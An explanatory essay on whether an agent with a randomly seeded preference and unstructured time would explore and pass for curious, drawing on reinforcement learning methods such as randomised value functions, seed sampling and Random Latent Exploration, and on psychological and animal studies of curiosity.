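# Can a machine given a random preference and free time behave as if it were curious?

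## The question and the terms it uses

Most artificial agents work towards a goal that a person has chosen, such as a score in a game or a correct answer. Researchers who study curiosity in machines ask what a system does when nobody has chosen a goal for it. One approach is to give the system a preference that serves no purpose. A programmer uses a random number generator to decide which situations the system will favour, then puts it somewhere it has never been and sets it no task. If it goes from place to place, tries things and comes back to some of them, a person who saw only a record of its movements might well call it curious. Could that person tell it apart from a system built to be curious?

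This is three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The first is whether the system would explore, that is, reach places and facts that are new to it. It might not, because its random preference may happen to favour the place where it starts, which would give it no reason to leave. The second is whether its exploration would pass as curiosity, which is roughly a desire to find something out that does not depend on any further use of the answer. A burglar who opens every door in a house to find the safe is exploring, but not out of curiosity. The third is whether the system would keep up an interest of its own, returning to one subject and going deeper into it after the novelty had gone. Even a system that searched a whole building and passed for curious might then settle permanently in the one room it prefers.

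### Reinforcement learning

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, describes the standard setup. The agent is the part that makes decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, which describes its present situation, such as its position in a maze. It picks an action *a* using its policy π, a rule that leads from states to actions. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward *r*, a number that may be zero or negative. Often the agent observes only part of the state, such as the stretch of maze corridor ahead.

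An agent that went for the largest immediate reward at every step would do badly wherever a dull corridor leads to a good room. What it learns to make large is therefore the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if it takes fifteen steps to reach, and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. This gives the agent a slight reason to hurry. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. γ can also be read as an assumption about how long the agent will last, with a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step. A γ of 0.95 then suits an agent that expects to last about twenty steps. Because outcomes usually depend partly on chance, the agent aims for the policy with the highest average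 return.

Many experiments divide an agent's time into episodes. In each episode, the agent acts until it reaches an end state or runs out of time, then starts again from the beginning, keeping what it has learned. Other experiments let the agent run continuously without restarting.

At first the agent does not know which actions lead to reward, so it has to try them, and each trial is a missed chance to use what it already knows. The simplest solution Murphy describes is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and, with some small probability, a random one. So even an agent with an ordinary task explores to some extent, and nobody would attribute that to curiosity. "Exploration" here refers to what an agent does, whatever the cause.

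Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that this framework leaves the source and nature of rewards unspecified. That makes a random preference possible, since the mathematics works just as well whether a random number generator produces the rewards or an engineer chooses them for a purpose.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Psychologists distinguish doing something for a prize, a high grade or a well-paid job from doing it for its own sake, and Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic motivation for reinforcement learning systems*, ask whether machines allow an analogous distinction. The usual answer classifies rewards by their source. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines extrinsic reward as coming from the environment and intrinsic reward as what the learner assigns to its own experience, usually to speed up learning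 or exploration. A typical intrinsic reward is a bonus that is large when the agent has rarely tried a given action in a given state. An agent without a task has only intrinsic reward. When there is a task, designers commonly add the two kinds of reward together, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 to set the balance, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

The boundary is less firm than the definition suggests. *Learning to Reason Efficiently* itself counts a reward for putting an answer between the correct formatting tags as intrinsic, which does not fit the psychologist's sense of doing something for its own sake. The word "environment" is also ambiguous. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the slides to their textbook, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. In that sense, a reward circuit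 in a robot's own head is part of the environment. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) deals with this by splitting the environment into an external part, which holds the task and the surroundings, and an internal part, which computes the intrinsic reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis go further and argue that intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals lie along a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them.

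A preference set by a random number generator does not fit well under either "extrinsic" or "intrinsic" reward. "Extrinsic" is misleading because the preference doesn't come from an outside task. "Intrinsic" is misleading because a fixed liking for one room doesn't depend on the agent's experience. The reward for that room is the same on the thousandth visit as on the first, whereas a bonus for rarely tried actions shrinks with every trial. It is clearer to use "intrinsic reward" for a number the system computes from its own experience and "seeded preference" for a liking set by a random draw. "Liking" and "preference" mean only that some states give a reinforcement learner larger rewards than others, and do not imply feeling.

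An animal's curiosity and a seeded preference also differ in origin. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues take an evolutionary view, in which selection favours reward functions that lead to success across many environments. On this view, animals are curious because curiosity helped them succeed. A seeded preference has not undergone such selection. If it still produced the same behaviour, an observer could not infer from the behaviour that selection was responsible.

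### What a random seed fixes

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from one number, the seed, and calculates a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In an experiment, the seed can determine the starting weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers inside it), the agent's random tries, the chance events in a simulated world and, here, the preference. A careful experimenter uses a separate seed for each of these, so they can keep the preference and rerun everything else with new seeds, or change only the preference.

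A random preference does not produce random behaviour. Once the draw picks a room, an agent that has learned the layout will go there as directly as if a person had chosen the room. Anyone with the seed and the program can repeat the draw to find out which room it picked, but an observer without them has only the agent's behaviour as evidence.

### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. On its own, it does nothing between requests. A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a description of the situation, the model writes a reply containing a command, and the program carries out the command and returns the result. Most agents also have a memory that lasts between sessions.

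Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, built an agent of this type, called Eko, from unmodified coding assistants and put it on a small simulated island. Eko receives the position, shape and colour of every object as text and acts through six commands, including moving, jumping, picking up and throwing. Every hour the program clears the session and resets the island but keeps Eko's files, which include a log of events and Eko's notes on how the island works. The model's weights do not change during a run, so anything Eko learns there must be stored in those files.

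The terms of reinforcement learning carry over only in part. The files and the text in front of the model serve as the state, and the model serves as the policy, but no reward arrives during the run. Identical starting files are also not equivalent to an identical seed. Cloos and colleagues started thirteen agents from the same island and the same files, and their histories diverged markedly. A language model ordinarily picks each next word by a random draw, and a small early difference can end up in the memory files and affect every later session.

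### Three designs

"Seeded random preference" can describe three quite different constructions.

The generator draws a **lifelong reward** once, before the agent's first step, and the agent keeps it permanently. In a small world, this reward can be a list with one number for each state. If there are too many states to list, a neural network with random weights can replace the list, since it turns any observation into a number and needs no training.

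With a **redrawn goal**, the generator picks a new target state *g* at the start of each episode. In Murphy's reward rule, the agent receives 1 if its state is *g* and 0 otherwise. The policy also takes the goal as an input, so the same agent in the same place acts differently depending on the target. This assumes that the agent knows the goal. Murphy also describes problems in which something that affects the rewards changes between episodes and stays hidden, so the agent may have to search again each time. An agent that walks to a known goal can look very different from one that searches for a hidden goal, even though both goals are drawn the same way.

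With a **planted preference**, the draw selects a topic or a disposition, such as knots, old bridges or a dislike of symmetry, and a developer writes it into a language model. The developer can add it to the instructions that the model reads at the start of each session, or change the model's weights by training it further on examples that display the preference. Eko uses instructions, the simpler method. Its SOUL.md file contains the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Cloos and colleagues chose those words themselves, so the disposition is planted but not randomly drawn. It would be a seeded preference if a generator had chosen it from a long list.

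Unlike the other two, the planted preference is added to a language model that has already been trained on a great deal of writing by and about curious people. A reinforcement learner in a simple experiment usually starts with no knowledge of its world and no other goals. If a language model with a planted taste for knots behaves as if it were curious, the behavior may come mostly from its earlier training rather than from the taste.

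### Free time

Free time is a period in which an agent can act but has no task, no score and no end state. It differs from a task that rarely gives a reward, though the two are easy to confuse. Murphy notes that in many problems the reward is zero for almost all states and actions, and an agent in a maze of that sort may wander for hours without receiving any. The agent still has a task, because there is a reward at the exit and its learning rule is designed for reaching it.

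Eko offers a cleaner contrast between free time and a task. The model had free time in the thirty-hour runs, where each session opened with the single word "Begin". In later one-hour tests, Cloos and colleagues gave it a task by replacing that word with a goal, such as getting as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point. The world and the model were the same in both cases, and no reward changed the weights in either.

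For a reinforcement learner, free time means time in which its rewards serve nobody else's purpose. The agent still needs rewards, because if they were all zero, every policy would have the same return and it would have nothing to learn from. In free time, the rewards come from either an intrinsic reward or a seeded preference.

Freedom also comes in degrees. Whenever Eko stopped, it received an automatic request not to stop, which included the line "Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The instructions also told it to keep its workspace tidy and look after its memory files. None of this told Eko which activity to pursue, but an agent under a standing request to keep going is not quite as free as a person with an empty afternoon, who may also do nothing. An agent whose instructions describe it as curious also has some reason to act curious.

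### Twenty rooms

An imaginary building makes the differences easier to see. It has twenty rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 20, with a door between neighboring rooms. The agent starts in room 1. At each step it can move one room left, move one room right, or stay and deal with whatever the room contains. If it tries to move left from room 1 or right from room 20, it hits a wall and stays where it was. The agent can read the number of the room it is in, but it has no map and does not know what a room contains until it has been there.

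Eighteen of the rooms, including room 1, are bare. One of the remaining two has a screen that shows a new random pattern at every step. No pattern gives any clue to the next, so watching the screen never improves an agent's predictions. The other room has a puzzle, which is a panel of lights that respond to buttons by a fixed but complicated rule. An agent's predictions about the lights will mostly be wrong at first, but they improve with practice, and the agent can eventually learn the rule completely.

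The building gives no rewards of its own, so any rewards depend on the agent placed in it. An agent with a lifelong reward has a fixed reward for each of the twenty rooms. An agent with a redrawn goal gets a new goal room at the start of every episode. A language-model agent reads a description of the room it is in, and its instructions include a preference, such as a fondness for prime numbers. An agent with an intrinsic reward has no favourite room, and its reward depends on how often it has been somewhere or how well it predicted what it saw. The onlooker sees only a log of the room and action at each step.

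## What curiosity is and how it shows in behaviour

To judge whether an agent in the twenty rooms is curious, an onlooker needs to know what curiosity looks like, but psychologists have not agreed on what the word covers. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015), a review, notes that some studies of curiosity examine people's desire for the answer to a trivia question, while others examine how people move their eyes over a scene. Much relevant work goes under other names, such as play or exploration.

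Three hard cases help show where the main accounts of curiosity disagree. A gossip asks why the couple next door have separated, then tells the rest of the street that evening. A rat looking for food leaves the part of a maze it knows and enters an unfamiliar passage. A private detective who charges by the hour spends a week finding out where a stranger goes on Thursdays. Most people would call the gossip curious, hesitate over the rat, and say the detective is doing her job.

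### Berlyne's kinds of curiosity

In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne drew two distinctions that researchers still use. As Kidd and Hayden summarise them, the first is between perceptual curiosity, which drives an animal towards new sights and sounds and fades as they become familiar, and epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge and belongs mainly to humans. The second is between specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, and diversive curiosity, a general desire for stimulation that boredom can bring on. Monkeys that work at a mechanical puzzle without a food reward show specific curiosity, while rats that have no task and prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze show diversive curiosity.

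In Berlyne's scheme, the gossip's curiosity is epistemic and specific, and the rat's is perceptual and perhaps diversive. The detective is classed with the gossip, because she too wants a particular piece of knowledge. The scheme sorts curiosity by what the creature is after, so it is little help in deciding whether someone who wants an answer only for the fee is curious at all.

There is also some doubt about whether the diversive kind is curiosity. According to *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, Berlyne regarded curiosity as a feature of specific exploration and left open how it relates to diversive exploration. *Boredom and curiosity* says that boredom arises when the surroundings offer little information and pushes an individual towards almost any other source, while curiosity arises from a gap in what the individual knows and pulls it towards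 whatever would fill that gap. The rat might be leaving a dull place without being drawn to anything in particular, and a record of one walk down one passage would look the same either way. We would need to watch several walks, past several possible distractions, to see whether the rat was heading for something.

### The information gap

George Loewenstein, who proposed the best-known theory of specific curiosity in 1994, compared this kind of curiosity to hunger. In his theory, a person who notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know feels deprived, and finding the answer relieves the feeling. Kidd and Hayden point out that, in this theory, a little information makes curiosity stronger, as a first bite can sharpen the appetite. Further information reduces curiosity only once the person has learned enough.

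This fits the gossip very well. Nobody wonders why a couple parted without having heard of them, but hearing about the shouting and the removal van can make it hard to think of much else. The theory is harder to apply to the rat, because nobody knows whether rats notice gaps in their knowledge. We could test the detective by having the client cancel the job on Wednesday evening. She was curious if she still wants to know where the man goes and feels the lack of an answer, but not if she takes another case and never thinks of him again.

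Researchers disagree about whether curiosity is unpleasant, as Loewenstein's comparison with hunger suggests it is. Kidd and Hayden contrast two brain-scanning studies. When people looked at blurred photographs in a study by Jepma and colleagues, their curiosity was associated with activity in regions that respond to unpleasant conditions, among other things. When people read trivia questions in the other study, it was associated with activity in regions that respond to the prospect of a reward. The behaviour may be similar in both cases, which is one reason to define curiosity by what it leads an agent to do.

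### The desire to know

Philosophers have mostly started from the desire for knowledge. For Dennis Whitcomb, curiosity is a desire that only knowledge satisfies, so a gossip who guesses the truth by luck still has reason to ask. Ilhan Inan holds that curious people must be aware of their own ignorance, which requires being able to think of something as unknown, as a detective does when she thinks of "the place he goes on Thursdays". Human adults can meet these conditions, but rats probably can't, because they would need some idea of what they do not know.

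Other philosophers allow for curiosity in animals by changing what the attitude is about. Jane Friedman treats curiosity as an attitude towards a question, just as belief is an attitude towards a statement. Peter Carruthers argues that animals have these questioning attitudes too, and that they don't need to think about their own minds to have them. A rat could be in a state that amounts to asking what is down the passage, and the state would end when it found out. Carruthers's version is more useful for judging a machine from its log, because it ties curiosity to a pattern that an observer can check, which is that the behaviour should end when it produces an answer.

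None of this accounts for the detective, who wants the answer to her question but is paid to find it. *Metacognition of curiosity* uses a narrower definition, in which curiosity is a desire for non-instrumental information, meaning information that does not lead directly to an immediate benefit such as money or food. By this definition, the detective is curious only if she would carry on without the fee, and the rat is not curious if it enters the passage only to look for its next meal.

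The gossip is less straightforward than she seems, because knowing who has fallen out with whom can be very useful. In *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, Lewis and colleagues studied this sort of appetite in 27 chimpanzees and 94 children aged four to six. Both preferred videos of others interacting to videos of a single individual, and young children and male chimpanzees gave up something material to get social information. Even if such knowledge has helped apes and people to survive, the gossip's interest is instrumental only if she herself has a use for the answer. *Metacognition of curiosity* argues that a species can acquire a desire for information because information is generally useful, while an individual can still want a particular answer with no use in mind.

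### Kidd and Hayden's broad definition

Kidd and Hayden doubt that an observer can apply the narrow definition. They describe a monkey that performs a colour task for a chance to look outside its cage. The monkey may want the view for its own sake, or it may wrongly believe that the view will reveal something it can act on. Or it may be following a general policy of gathering information, which evolution has favoured because information is so often useful. The monkey cannot tell us which is true. Similarly, a child who picks a risky door over a safe one may be curious or may simply like risk.

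They define curiosity as a drive for information, leaving open whether it comes from inside or outside and whether the creature is conscious of it. They even treat the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as a source of clues. When placed on a new patch, the worm searches nearby for about fifteen minutes, then makes long, directed moves elsewhere. This works better over time than following the scent of food, because the worm learns about its surroundings as well as eating.

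On the broad definition, the gossip, the rat, the detective and the burglar looking for the safe are all curious. That definition is reasonable for biologists who want to compare many species before they argue about boundaries, but it makes the question about machines too easy. An agent that searches a building for the one room it has been set to prefer would count as curious simply because it is gathering information. The narrower definition leaves the question open, but answering it requires finding behaviour that reveals the motive, which several experimenters have tried to do.

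### Paying for information of no use

The most direct way to test for curiosity is to offer an animal information it cannot use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, did this with two rhesus macaques. On each trial, two coloured targets appeared on a screen, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. A few seconds later it received either a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever colour it chose. While it waited, the screen showed a shape, which indicated the size of the coming drink if the monkey had chosen one colour and was picked at random if it had chosen the other. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other nearly always.

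Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran a second version of the experiment to test whether the monkeys wanted the information because it helped them prepare for the water. A monkey that knows a large drink is coming might, for example, get its mouth ready and enjoy the water more. In this version, an informative shape always appeared well before the water, so the monkeys could prepare on every trial. They could choose only whether to learn the result at once or slightly later, and both still preferred to know at once. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative colour, so they were not just fond of a particular colour.

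Getting the information in those experiments required no sacrifice, and even a very slight preference can decide a choice between otherwise equal options. *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) measured how much water monkeys would give up for information. The monkeys chose between gambles that differed in the amount of water at stake and in whether an early cue revealed the result. By varying the amounts, the experimenters could find the point at which a monkey no longer cared which gamble it got. The University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, reported that the monkeys took the informative gamble even when its winnings were up to 25% smaller. They also gave up more water for the information when more was at stake. An animal's other preferences can evidently affect what it wants to find out,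 even when finding out will not help satisfy them.

Even so, the monkeys may not have wanted knowledge. A shape that reliably comes before a large drink may become pleasant in itself, as a dinner bell does. If the pleasure of the good shape outweighs the disappointment of the bad one, a monkey will choose the informative colour in the hope of seeing the good shape. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment cannot exclude this. Findings in pigeons make this worry more serious. Kidd and Hayden report that pigeons prefer an option that yields two food pellets on average to one that yields three, if the poorer option comes with a cue that predicts the food. The researchers who found this compared the pigeons to human gamblers.

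Other evidence is more consistent with a desire to know. *To know or not to know*, a review of animal studies, reports that humans and monkeys prefer information more strongly when they are more uncertain. Columbia University describes research by Jennifer Bussell and colleagues in which mice were more likely to choose information the longer they had to wait for a drink. This could be because uncertainty is unpleasant, but early news would also give a mouse longer to look forward to its drink, and Columbia's account mentions this pleasure of anticipation as a rival explanation.

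Trivia questions largely avoid this difficulty, because the answer is rarely good or bad news for the person who hears it. In *The wick in the candle of learning*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009) let people spend a limited supply of tokens, or wait, to find out answers, and people spent more on the answers they were more curious about. Kidd and Hayden add that the participants could have had the answers free after the session. They were therefore only getting the answers earlier, like the monkeys, who would have discovered the size of the drink within seconds anyway. These experiments show that both species are impatient to know, but not how much either would give up to avoid never knowing.

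### Looking for what is missing

Kang and colleagues also asked people how confident they were of each answer before showing it to them. Curiosity was lowest when people had no idea and when they were nearly certain, and highest when they had some idea but lacked confidence. We would expect this from Loewenstein's comparison of curiosity with appetite. The brain-scanning part of the study was small, with 19 people and 40 questions according to the magazine Nautilus, but the curiosity pattern does not depend on the scans.

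An experiment by Schulz and Bonawitz, which Kidd and Hayden describe, distinguishes curiosity about a gap in knowledge from attraction to novelty. A child and an adult played with a red box that had two levers and two puppets inside. For some children, the two levers always went down together and both puppets popped up in the middle, so they couldn't tell which lever worked which puppet. Other children saw the levers work one at a time. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box and left the child alone for a minute. A child attracted by novelty would go to the yellow box. The children who had seen the levers pressed together preferred the red one, and they played with it more than the children who already knew how it worked.

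In a related study by Cook and colleagues, children had to work out which beads made a box play music. When two beads were stuck together, some children held the pair so that only one bead touched the box. They had designed an action that would produce the answer, rather than just going to where the answer was. Neither study offered a prize for working out the toy, so the children's choices are hard to explain as a means to something else, though a child may also enjoy making a puppet jump.

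### Neither too simple nor too complex

A learner also has to decide what to ignore. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, studied this in babies of seven and eight months. In their first experiment, 42 babies watched animated boxes that opened and closed, each with a different probability of having a toy inside. An eye-tracker ended the sequence when the baby looked away for a full second.

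The researchers used a simple statistical model to estimate how surprising each event should be to someone who had watched the sequence so far. They measured surprise in bits, as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the event's probability. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter carries 2. Suppose a toy has appeared four times in a row. A learner who began with no expectation either way might now put the chance of a fifth appearance at five in six. Another appearance would then carry about 0.26 bits, and an empty box about 2.6.

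The babies were most likely to look away at events that were either very predictable or very surprising, and least likely to at around 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 42%. The effect in this experiment was small and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. A one-unit rise in the researchers' measure of distance from average complexity made looking away about 5% more likely. The result was clearer in a second experiment, with 30 babies and three boxes on the screen at once. There, the same rise made looking away 31% more likely, or 43% when the model also accounted for which event had come just before.

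The babies in the experiment looked away at single surprising events. This does not quite show that babies turn away from what they cannot learn, because a surprising event can belong to a sequence that a patient viewer would eventually learn to predict. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a run of surprises may be a sign that there is nothing to learn, which would make looking away a sensible rule of thumb. They also accept that other attractions, such as faces, can override the effect. Kyoto University's *Gaming monkeys' curiosity* (2026) notes that few researchers have looked for the same bias towards moderate complexity in other animals.

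The idea that curiosity avoids the unlearnable draws heavily on theory. Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer, in *Motivated Cognition*, propose that curiosity is a family of mechanisms, ranging from a simple attraction to novelty up to deliberate reflection on what one knows. They suggest that these mechanisms evolved to steer animals towards activities in which they are learning fastest and away from random ones. Engineers have built the same principle into machines.

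### Five marks of curiosity

The accounts and experiments suggest five signs of curiosity that an observer could look for in a record of behaviour. Each sign could have another cause, so several signs in the same agent are stronger evidence of curiosity than one.

1. It pays for information of no use. The agent gives up time, water, tokens or some other thing it wants for an answer that will not help it to get anything else. The detective fails here if she drops the question as soon as the fee stops. The evidence for this mark is the strongest of the five, although an animal may pay for the pleasure of good news, and an agent that wrongly expects an answer to be useful will pay for it too.

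2. It aims at gaps in its own knowledge. Where the agent goes depends on what it has already found out, so two agents in the same building with different histories should investigate different things. The children who went back to the red box did so because of what they had not been able to work out. An agent that always prefers the newest object, or the same room, does not show this mark.

3. It stops when the question is answered. Once the agent knows how something works, its attention to that thing falls. A detective who charges by the hour has a reason to keep the inquiry going, whereas a curious person has what they wanted. Stopping is weak evidence when it occurs alone, because an agent may also stop when it is tired, or when it has found the object it was looking for.

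4. It leaves what cannot be learned. In the building of twenty rooms, the agent might watch the random screen for a while, but it should give up when its predictions fail to improve, and it should stay longer with the panel of lights. The babies' behaviour points this way without proving it. An agent needs some experience of failure before it can leave for this reason, so a brief visit to the screen says little.

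5. It goes on to new questions raised by the answer. An agent that has learned what one button does might try two together, or look for the same rule elsewhere. Loewenstein's idea that a little information increases the appetite for more supports this mark, as does an older theory, by Dember and Earl, that learners seek greater complexity as their knowledge grows. The experiments with monkeys and trivia questions could not have shown it, because the experimenters chose every question.

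## How a random preference makes a learning system explore

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes taking a random action now and then as the most widely used way to explore, and calls it dithering. Dithering works poorly when an agent has to go a long way before it meets anything new, because each random action is independent of the one before and often undoes it. A random preference is also chosen by chance, but a single draw determines a long run of actions.

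### Nineteen moves in the twenty rooms

Suppose an agent starts in room 1 of the imaginary building, already knows the layout, and has 19 moves, just enough to reach room 20. If it tosses a coin before each move to choose left or right, it reaches room 20 only if all 19 tosses send it right, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁹, or one in 524,288. On average, the agent sees about five and a half rooms, including the one it starts in.

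If the agent has a favourite room, drawn with equal probability from the twenty at the start of each episode, and walks straight there, it reaches room 20 on average once in 20 episodes. When its favourite is room *k*, it sees rooms 1 to *k*, so it sees an average of 10.5 rooms per episode.

A favourite drawn once for life gives the same 10.5 rooms on the first walk, but nothing afterwards. The agent stays in its favourite room however much free time remains, and one agent in twenty never leaves room 1. An agent with a redrawn goal gets another chance each time. After five episodes, each starting from room 1, it has seen every room up to the highest of its five favourites. The chance that all five lie within the first *k* rooms is (*k*/20)⁵, which puts the average number of rooms seen at

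20 − [(1/20)⁵ + (2/20)⁵ + … + (19/20)⁵] ≈ 17.1.

Redrawing the favourite too often can make the far end harder to reach. If the agent drew a new favourite before every move, it would go right from room 1 with probability 19/20, from room 2 with probability 18/20, and so on down to 1/20 from room 19. The chance of moving right 19 times in a row is then about one in 43 million, much lower than if the agent tossed a coin for each move. Near the far end, most of the building lies behind the agent, so a new favourite usually sends it back towards the middle. A preference has to last long enough for the agent to act on it, but not for ever, because an agent that never redraws stops exploring when it reaches its favourite room.

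This arithmetic assumes an agent that already knows where everything is and how to get there. A learning system has to find that out, and researchers have tried several ways of giving it a random preference to follow while it learns.

### Random guesses about value

Deep exploration requires many consistent steps in one direction before the learner finds anything new. Osband and colleagues illustrate it with a diver in an *N* × *N* grid. She starts in the top left corner, and each move takes her down one row and one column to the left or right. Each move right along the diagonal reduces her reward by 0.01/*N*. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. The diver also has to learn, cell by cell, which of her two actions moves her right.

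In a grid of *N* rows, random actions reach the chest with probability (1/2)*ᴺ* per episode, so with 50 rows the expected wait is about 10¹⁵ episodes. A diver who always does what currently looks best never goes, because the chest is worth nothing on average and moving toward it carries a penalty. Rewarding her for immediate information doesn't help either. Once she knows which action means "right" in the first cell, taking it again teaches her nothing there, so she stops accepting the penalty.

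Osband and colleagues propose a solution called randomised value functions. A value function is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from each action in each state. Most agents keep one estimate, but this agent draws one at random before each episode from those that are plausible given its experience so far, then behaves for the whole episode as if it were correct. Half the time, the diver will draw an estimate in which the chest contains treasure, and she will head right as far as she knows how. Each of these dives teaches her the correct action in at least one more cell, so she can expect to know the best policy within 2*N* episodes, or 100 for the grid of 50 rows. In large worlds, where an agent can't list the plausible estimates, it can get a similar effect by fitting its value function to past data with random noise added.

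Neural networks make this harder because several networks trained on the same data may also give similar estimates for states the data do not cover, which leaves the agent no range to draw from. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposes using a group of networks, each with its own fixed random function added to its output. Training cancels out this function where the agent has experience, but it remains elsewhere, so each network gives high estimates to different unvisited states only because of its own random function.

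This behaviour looks like a preference for certain places while it lasts, but it comes from a guess about a reward outside the agent. Once the diver opens the chest and finds a bomb, she has no reason to go back. If an agent in free time knew there was no outside reward, it would have nothing to guess about, so this method would not make it explore.

### One seed for each agent

The twenty-room calculation has a counterpart in work on teams of agents that explore the same world at once and share what they find. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) argues that such a team needs to adapt to new information, keep to a plan long enough to learn from it, and divide the work. In the paper's method, seed sampling, each agent draws a random seed at the start and keeps it.

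Each agent's seed acts as a fixed bias. In the simplest version, an agent's guess about how good something is equals μ + σ*z*, where μ is the team's current best estimate, σ is the team's uncertainty, and *z* is the agent's seed. Suppose the estimate for some route is 0 with an uncertainty of 10. An agent whose seed for that route is 1.5 guesses 15 and sets out, while one whose seed is −1 guesses −10 and goes elsewhere. If a teammate then tries the route and reports a reward of 4, give or take 1, the uncertainty falls to about 1, so the same seed has much less influence and the first agent's guess drops to about 5.5.

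One simulated world is a line of 100 positions. The agents start in the middle, knowing that one end gives a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100, but not which is which. Each step that doesn't reach an end carries a penalty of 1. As soon as any agent reaches an end, they all learn which end has the reward. When each agent redraws its guess at every move, the team wanders around the middle and hardly ever finds out, and adding more agents doesn't help. With fixed seeds, about half the agents head each way, and they turn round if a teammate reports that the reward is at the other end. Optimistic agents, which assume the best that the evidence allows, all go the same way, which is good enough here because reaching either end shows which one has the reward.

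Optimism does badly when there are more places to check. Given ten separate routes, the optimists crowded onto the most uncertain one, and it took 100,000 of them to match the average result of 100 seeded agents. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy also tested 10,000 agents looking for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network. They measured regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. Total regret was 49.9% higher for the optimists than for the seeded agents, and 191% higher for agents that redrew at every move. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extended the idea to balancing a pole on a cart, again with seeds that stayed fixed throughout the experiment. Performance rose quickly as the number of agents grew.

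Two of these agents run the same program, though an onlooker might say that one is drawn to the left of the world and the other to the right, as if each had its own interests. This difference shrinks as they learn.

### Random Latent Exploration

The methods above tie the random draw to an unknown outside reward. Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a random reward for its own sake, which is much closer to the redrawn goal in the twenty rooms. The reward for arriving in state *s* is

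*F*(*s*, *z*) = φ(*s*) · *z*

Here φ(*s*) is a short list of numbers that a neural network produces from the state, *z* is a random list of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the network describes one room as (0.6, 0.8) and another as (−0.8, 0.6). If *z* is (1, 0), the reward is 0.6 in the first room and −0.8 in the second. If the next *z* is (−1, 0), both rewards change sign, and the second room now has the higher reward. The program draws a new *z* at the start of each trajectory, or after a set number of steps in long trajectories, and adds a small multiple of *F* to any reward from the task.

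The agent receives *z* as an input, just as it would receive a redrawn goal. When Mahankali and colleagues withheld *z*, performance fell in Venture, an Atari game with rare rewards. The reward must also depend on the state. When they replaced this reward with pure noise, which favours no state over any other, results became much worse across a set of simulated robot tasks.

Their first experiment comes closest to free time. They put agents in a 50 by 50 grid, divided by walls into four rooms with single-cell gaps between them, and gave no task reward for 2.5 million steps. PPO, a standard learner that relied on random actions, spent most of its time around the starting room. The agent with random rewards spread its visits over all four rooms. Two other methods also got well beyond the first room. NoisyNet adds noise to the network's weights, and random network distillation (RND) uses a random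 network to measure how unfamiliar a state is rather than to set preferences among states.

The remaining tests had task rewards. In the 57 Atari games, the method had a higher typical score than PPO, NoisyNet or RND, when measured on a scale that compares scores with a human player's and averages the middle half of the results. It also had the best average score of the four in roughly half of the individual games. These are some of the results:

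| Game | PPO | RND | NoisyNet | Random Latent Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 949 | 2,944 | 1,748 | 4,659 |
| Video Pinball | 32,654 | 35,276 | 28,237 | 84,826 |
| Venture | 401 | 969 | 0 | 783 |
| Hero | 25,496 | 14,695 | 11,433 | 9,669 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,077 | 4,407 | 0 | 79 |

In nine simulated robot tasks, the method was more likely than not to beat either PPO or RND on a given task, but its overall score only matched RND's. Some of its advantage in Atari may come from the learning rate and discount factor, which Mahankali and colleagues also changed from those of standard PPO.

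The failure in Montezuma's Revenge is the most informative result for a comparison with curiosity. The player must get through a series of dangerous rooms to find a few widely separated rewards. The agent with random preferences scored 79 even with much longer training than in the other games, possibly because its random reward is as likely to favour a room it has seen a thousand times as one it has never entered. RND's reward falls as a room becomes familiar, so an agent keeps having a reason to move on.

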